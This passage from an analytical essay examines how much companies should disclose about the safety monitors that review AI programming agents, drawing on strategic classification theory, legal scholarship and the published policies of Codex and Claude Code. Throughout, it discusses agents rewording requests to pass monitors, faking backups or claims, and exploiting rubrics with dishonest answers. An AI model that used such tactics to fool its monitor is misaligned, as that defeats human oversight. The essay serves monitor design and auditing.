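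Training the monitor on successful appeals changes the monitor rather than the agent. An agent that reads a denial and tries another command learns nothing lasting unless the company later trains on that session.

### Agents that only read the criteria

None of the training experiments shows what an agent does when it only reads the criteria while it works, but Mahmoud and colleagues have one relevant result. When they put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel gave it 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. The models trained with the weak grader never saw the rubric, and they peaked at 0.38 and 0.36. Reading the criteria raised the score far more than training did. The judges are fairly hard to fool, so the model probably did meet many of the criteria. But the comparison doesn't show whether the answers were better in ways the rubric didn't mention.

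In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks that nobody can complete honestly. An attacking model then read each rubric and tried to get the highest score it could, honestly or not. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using documents that contain no trials of prevention. The rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero. The attacker answered "0.0%" and got 100 points, while an honest answer that no estimate was possible got 36.

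A dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. These figures are unreliable because they also depend on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept 45 of the attacks fixed, the rate ranged from 33% to 76%. On the 45 hardest tasks, asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced successful attacks for all three models tested. The number fell from 30 to 22 with Claude Sonnet 5, but the other two reductions could easily be due to chance. No attacks succeeded against rubrics based on an answer key that listed the forbidden claims.

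This shows that a model can exploit criteria it has only read if someone tells it to, but not how often an agent with an ordinary task would do so. An agent that knows the rule about deletions might word its request to get past the monitor, or it might make the backup that the rule requires. To find out, researchers would need to give the same agents the same tasks with and without the monitor's criteria, and have people who haven't seen the criteria check what happened to the branches.

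## How much to disclose, and to whom

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to the effects of disclosure is strategic classification, a theory of decisions about parties who can change their behaviour, by spending effort or money, to get a better result. It predicts which parties will change their behaviour, and how, once a decision-maker publishes a rule.

### When everyone knows the rule

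In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a game with two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second reads the rule and may change the features it depends on before the decision. For example, the number of books in a pupil's home predicts success at school, but if a school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The second player makes such a change if they would gain more from being accepted than they would lose by making the change.

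Suppose a monitor scores requests from 0 to 1 for how safe they appear, and only requests that start at 0.6 or above deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1, and raising the score takes effort worth 5 per unit, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.2. If the published threshold is 0.6, anyone who starts at 0.4 or above can pass. The decision-maker can raise the threshold to 0.8, which is worth reaching only from 0.6 or above. The verdicts are then correct again, but an honest party at 0.65 has to spend effort worth 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 to pass, which is three quarters of the benefit.

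This result assumes that both sides know the rule and the costs, that each party makes its best response, and that the changes don't make anyone more deserving. Hardt and colleagues show that finding the best rule is still computationally intractable in general, though they give an efficient method for some simple kinds of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a locally best rule is intractable in general.

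AI agents can compare many wordings of a request quickly, so they may come closer to the best response than people do. The assumption about cost is the weak one, because an agent can reword a request with almost no effort. In the example, raising the threshold stops working once the cost per unit of change is below 2.5, because parties below 0.6 can then reach the top of the scale. If a monitor scores only the agent's own words, there may be no threshold that separates safe requests from dangerous ones.

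### Criteria that are safe to publish

Some changes that people make to pass are real improvements. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a published rule can encourage these. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying raises only the homework mark. The teacher can find weights that make studying the student's best choice exactly when

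(test gain from studying / test gain from cheating) + (homework gain from studying / homework gain from copying) ≥ 1

where each gain is per hour of effort. The left side is the number of hours of cheating and copying needed to match one hour of study. If studying adds 2 to each mark, and cheating and copying add 3 to theirs, matching an hour of study takes 80 minutes. The right weights will therefore make the student study, even though cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark. If studying adds only 1 to each mark, 40 minutes of cheating and copying is enough, and no weights will make her study.

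The model assumes that the teacher knows these rates and that the student spends all her effort on raising her grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead models people who want to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully know the rule. This setting is closer to a monitor that only allows or blocks actions, because an agent gains nothing from exceeding the threshold.

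In the branch case, an agent can claim to have checked for unmerged work with far less effort than checking takes, so a criterion that accepts the claim is unsafe to publish. Publishing the criterion is much safer if the monitor's own software looks up the merge status in Git. A criterion that requires a backup needs similar care, because an agent could save an empty file and call it a backup.

A company can also publish a criterion that is easy to fake if it checks some of the claims. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such audits to the theory:

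price of faking = cost of the fake + chance of detection × loss if caught

In one example, a loan applicant can earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport her assets at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1 to her, and if she is caught misreporting, she loses it and pays a penalty of 1. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she misreports. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so she earns the credential. A 20% chance would be just enough to deter her.

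Without the extra penalty, the chance would have to be 40%. The case without it may be closer to that of an AI agent, which can lose permission to act but has no money or account of its own. The model also assumes that parties know the chance of detection and respond rationally to it, which may not be true of an agent. Because audits can also harm honest people through false accusations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti recommend just enough auditing to deter faking. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, which is a reason not to let it set the penalties alone.

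### What secrecy costs

Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a company's rule secret may not prevent gaming, because outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret score. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

Secrecy can also make the verdicts less accurate. Suppose the company in the first example sets the threshold at 0.8 but doesn't publish it. A deserving party at 0.65 guesses that it is 0.7, spends 0.25 to reach 0.7, and still fails. Another at 0.7 guesses that it is 0.6, changes nothing, and also fails. Both would have passed if they had known the threshold.

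Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when parties guess the rule − error rate when they know it

A simulation used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper to model how applicants respond to a secret rule. Each applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when samples were small and by about 4 when they contained 4,096 results. Among deserving applicants who knew little, roughly half failed but would have passed under a published rule. Applicants with few connections on the platform's social network were especially disadvantaged.

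Secrecy can also help the company. If nobody can guess the rule, nobody can game it, and the company can leave the threshold at 0.6. Ghalme and colleagues' main results apply to a company that has already raised its threshold to counter gaming and doesn't know what people will guess. A company that runs a monitor knows more, because it can test the same AI agents thousands of times and see how they respond. But an honest agent in a single session may know only the name of the rule that blocked it, while an attacker can run many sessions and pool the results. Secrecy may therefore hinder the honest agent more than the attacker.

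A company can also reveal part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people deserve to pass from 1.9. People gain 1 by passing and lose 1 for each unit by which they change their score. If the company has to publish its threshold, its best choice is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then finds it worthwhile to reach 2, and only 55% of verdicts are correct.

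Every verdict becomes correct if people know only that the threshold is either 1.8, which they think is 90% likely, or 2, which is the truth. Someone at 1.85 already expects a 90% chance of passing, and the other 10% isn't worth moving up 0.15 to her, so she stays where she is and fails. Someone at 1.95 needs to move up only 0.05, so she does and passes.

In that example, the company would do equally well by saying nothing, because people already consider only those two thresholds. With a small change to the example, partial disclosure can work better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose people initially think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 0.5, a 9% chance that it is 1.8 and a 1% chance that it is 2. If the company says nothing, most deserving people don't move up, and 95.5% of verdicts are correct. If it announces that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, all verdicts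 are correct.

Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that the company knows those beliefs, and that each person gets one attempt. Copies of a single AI model might share beliefs, but an agent that can retry learns from its first denial that the threshold is 2. The method also relies on leaving people mistaken about the threshold. Someone who fails at 1.85 can't tell whether the company followed its own rule, so the method is a poor basis for appeals.

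### The dispute over gaming

Legal scholars disagree about how far the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing an algorithm's estimate without changing what the estimate is meant to measure. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to improve a health score is gaming, but taking up exercise is not. People can also game a system by avoiding it, reporting false information or flooding it with misleading data. One set of US police guidelines treated a single car key, fast-food bags and an air freshener as possible signs of a drug courier, and a drug ring that learned this could tidy its cars to avoid suspicion.

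Bambauer and Zarsky describe a conflict among accuracy, autonomy, efficiency and fairness between groups. They decline to rank these values, and they don't conclude that rules should always be secret. They note that richer and better-educated people are usually better at gaming rules, so an open rule can also favour them.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies and governments overstate the threat of gaming. Gaming does harm only if the rule relies on a loose substitute for what matters, people can easily change that substitute, and changing it gets them a result they don't deserve. Complicated algorithms are also hard to game, because a person may have to change many features at once. Cofone and Strandburg would often disclose the features without their weights, much as lenders do with reason codes. They add that a company may have selfish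 reasons for secrecy, so nobody should accept its warnings about gaming without checking them.

An earlier draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), praises Bambauer and Zarsky's article as a serious treatment of gaming but says the article doesn't closely examine when disclosure leads to gaming. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further with a deliberately speculative proposal that people should have a right to game systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. Such a right could protect someone from an unfair rule, but it would be a poor principle for a monitor that guards other people's work.

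Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument about people. The banned security tester can't easily forge a contract that her client will confirm, so telling her that a contract would help does little harm. Their argument is weaker for AI agents, which can change many features of a request in seconds. They also consider false inputs a minor problem because decision-makers can use data from third parties. That protects a monitor that gets its facts from Git, but not one that reads the agent's own account. Their case for disclosing some parts and withholding others still holds for agents, but which parts to disclose must depend on the reader.

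### Who should see what

The table shows one possible division. Detection signals are the clues a monitor uses to catch attackers, such as a decoy password that no honest user would access.

| | Agent | Operator | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence in the case | References to material it has already read | Yes, without other people's private data | Yes | No |
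| Findings | Those that decided the verdict | All | All | Error rates only |
| Weights | No | Yes, where the agent can't read them | Yes | No |
| Threshold | No | Yes, where the agent can't read it | Yes | No |
| Detection signals | No | No | Yes, in confidence | No |

The public column can't include anything the agent's column leaves out, because an agent may find public material through a web search or learn it in later training. For the same reason, a company that shows the weights to an operator should keep them off any machine where the agent can open files.

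**Rules.** An agent can't deliberately follow a rule it doesn't know, and an operator can't argue that a rule she hasn't seen doesn't cover her case. An auditor needs the rules to check verdicts. Publishing them also lets outsiders such as the colleague object before the agent deletes anything.

**Evidence.** The agent needs only a reference to a message to point out another message that the monitor overlooked, and a reference gives the agent no new private material. The operator needs to read the passages to dispute them, but the company should remove details about other customers or staff that she has no right to see. The auditor needs all the evidence to rerun the verdict. The public does not need to read private code and conversations.

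The findings that decided the verdict tell the agent what to fix, which the name of the rule alone may not. The full list would also show a dishonest agent which of its dangerous steps the monitor missed. The operator needs the full list because correcting one finding can make another one decide the verdict. The auditor needs it to measure the monitor's error rate on each criterion, and publishing those rates lets everyone else judge the monitor.

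**Weights and threshold.** An agent that knew the earlier rubric's weights and threshold could put all its effort into making the deletion look reversible, since that finding is pivotal. The operator needs the same numbers to choose her evidence, and her employer needs the threshold to argue that it is too strict. The auditor uses the weights and threshold to recompute the score. When the operator is suspected of misuse, the company could tell her only which findings were pivotal and show the numbers to the reviewer instead.

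Detection signals such as decoy passwords stop working once a thief knows about them. The operator shouldn't see them, because she or someone using her account may be the thief. She should still learn what she is accused of doing and which rule that would break. An outside auditor has to see the signals, because otherwise nobody outside the company could discover that one was catching innocent people.

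### What the two companies publish

Both companies whose monitors review programming agents already disclose their rules. OpenAI publishes the default Auto-review policy in Codex's open-source repository. Businesses can replace part of it, and users can write their own version, although the business's settings take precedence. Codex also keeps transcripts of the monitor's reviews on users' machines by default, so they can study past verdicts or ask Codex to analyse them.

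According to Anthropic, Claude Code prints its default rules when the user runs `claude auto-mode defaults`, and `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in force after changes by the user and their employer. A user who sees a denial labeled "Git Destructive" can look up the full wording of that rule. Another command uses an AI model to find custom rules that are ambiguous or likely to cause false positives. An agent that can run commands could presumably print the rules too, so the agent and the user may see the same text.

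This matches the first row of the table. The rows on weights and the threshold are harder to apply, because both companies write their policies in ordinary language and a model weighs the considerations. There may be no list of weights to reveal, even to an auditor, who would have to estimate each rule's influence by changing the inputs and rerunning the monitor.

Publishing these rules probably carries little risk, since most describe harmful actions rather than the clues that reveal them. Knowing that a monitor forbids sending passwords to strangers doesn't make it much easier to send them. Both companies also want customers to adapt the rules, so customers need to be able to read them. The companies' openness therefore doesn't show that publishing the signals behind account bans would be safe.

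### Delayed, changing and sealed disclosure

A company can keep some details secret until it reaches a verdict and then explain that verdict to the person affected. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that US police have a similar duty to document their grounds for every arrest and most stops and searches. The company's explanation gives the banned tester something to dispute, and the company doesn't have to publish a guide for everyone in advance.

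The objection is that repeated explanations add up to a guide for evading the monitor. If a monitor has 20 secret rules, each equally likely to cause a denial, and each denial reveals one of them, someone would see all 20 after about 72 denials on average. An ordinary user might never have that many, but an attacker could provoke them in an afternoon. Explanations after the event therefore work better for account bans, where an attacker loses an account with each attempt, than for blocked commands.

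A company can also change its criteria often, which Bambauer and Zarsky list among the standard responses to gaming. Employers, for example, can keep changing their recruitment tests so that applicants can't memorise the answers. But honest users then have to keep adjusting too, and a monitor may block on Tuesday what it allowed on Monday. Every change also adds another version that the company must keep available for appeals. Changing the criteria does little against an agent whose false claims satisfy every version.

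Held-out criteria stay secret while the others are public. A company might publish a rule that agents must make a backup before a deletion, and secretly test whether a sample of those backups can be restored. If 2% fail before it publishes the rule and 10% fail six months later, agents may be learning to make backups that look valid but can't be restored. This is the idea of a second monitor that nobody trains on, applied to published rules.

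People can't contest a criterion they don't know about, so a held-out criterion should never be the sole reason for a block or a ban. The company can use it to decide which published rules need fixing or which cases a person should review. If a review then leads to an adverse verdict, the company should disclose the finding, even though this reveals the criterion and means the company will need new ones to hold out.

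An auditor bound to confidentiality can examine the details that have to stay secret, much as a European court or data protection authority can examine a disputed trade secret. The auditor could check whether the signals are accurate, whether they single out a particular profession, and whether the company really needs to hide them.

The banned tester would still have to trust an auditor whose reasoning she can't fully see, and the company may be paying that auditor. A public body could appoint the auditor instead, and the tester could submit questions and evidence. The auditor might then tell her whether the monitor would still have flagged her sessions if it had been given her contract, without revealing which signal triggered the flag.
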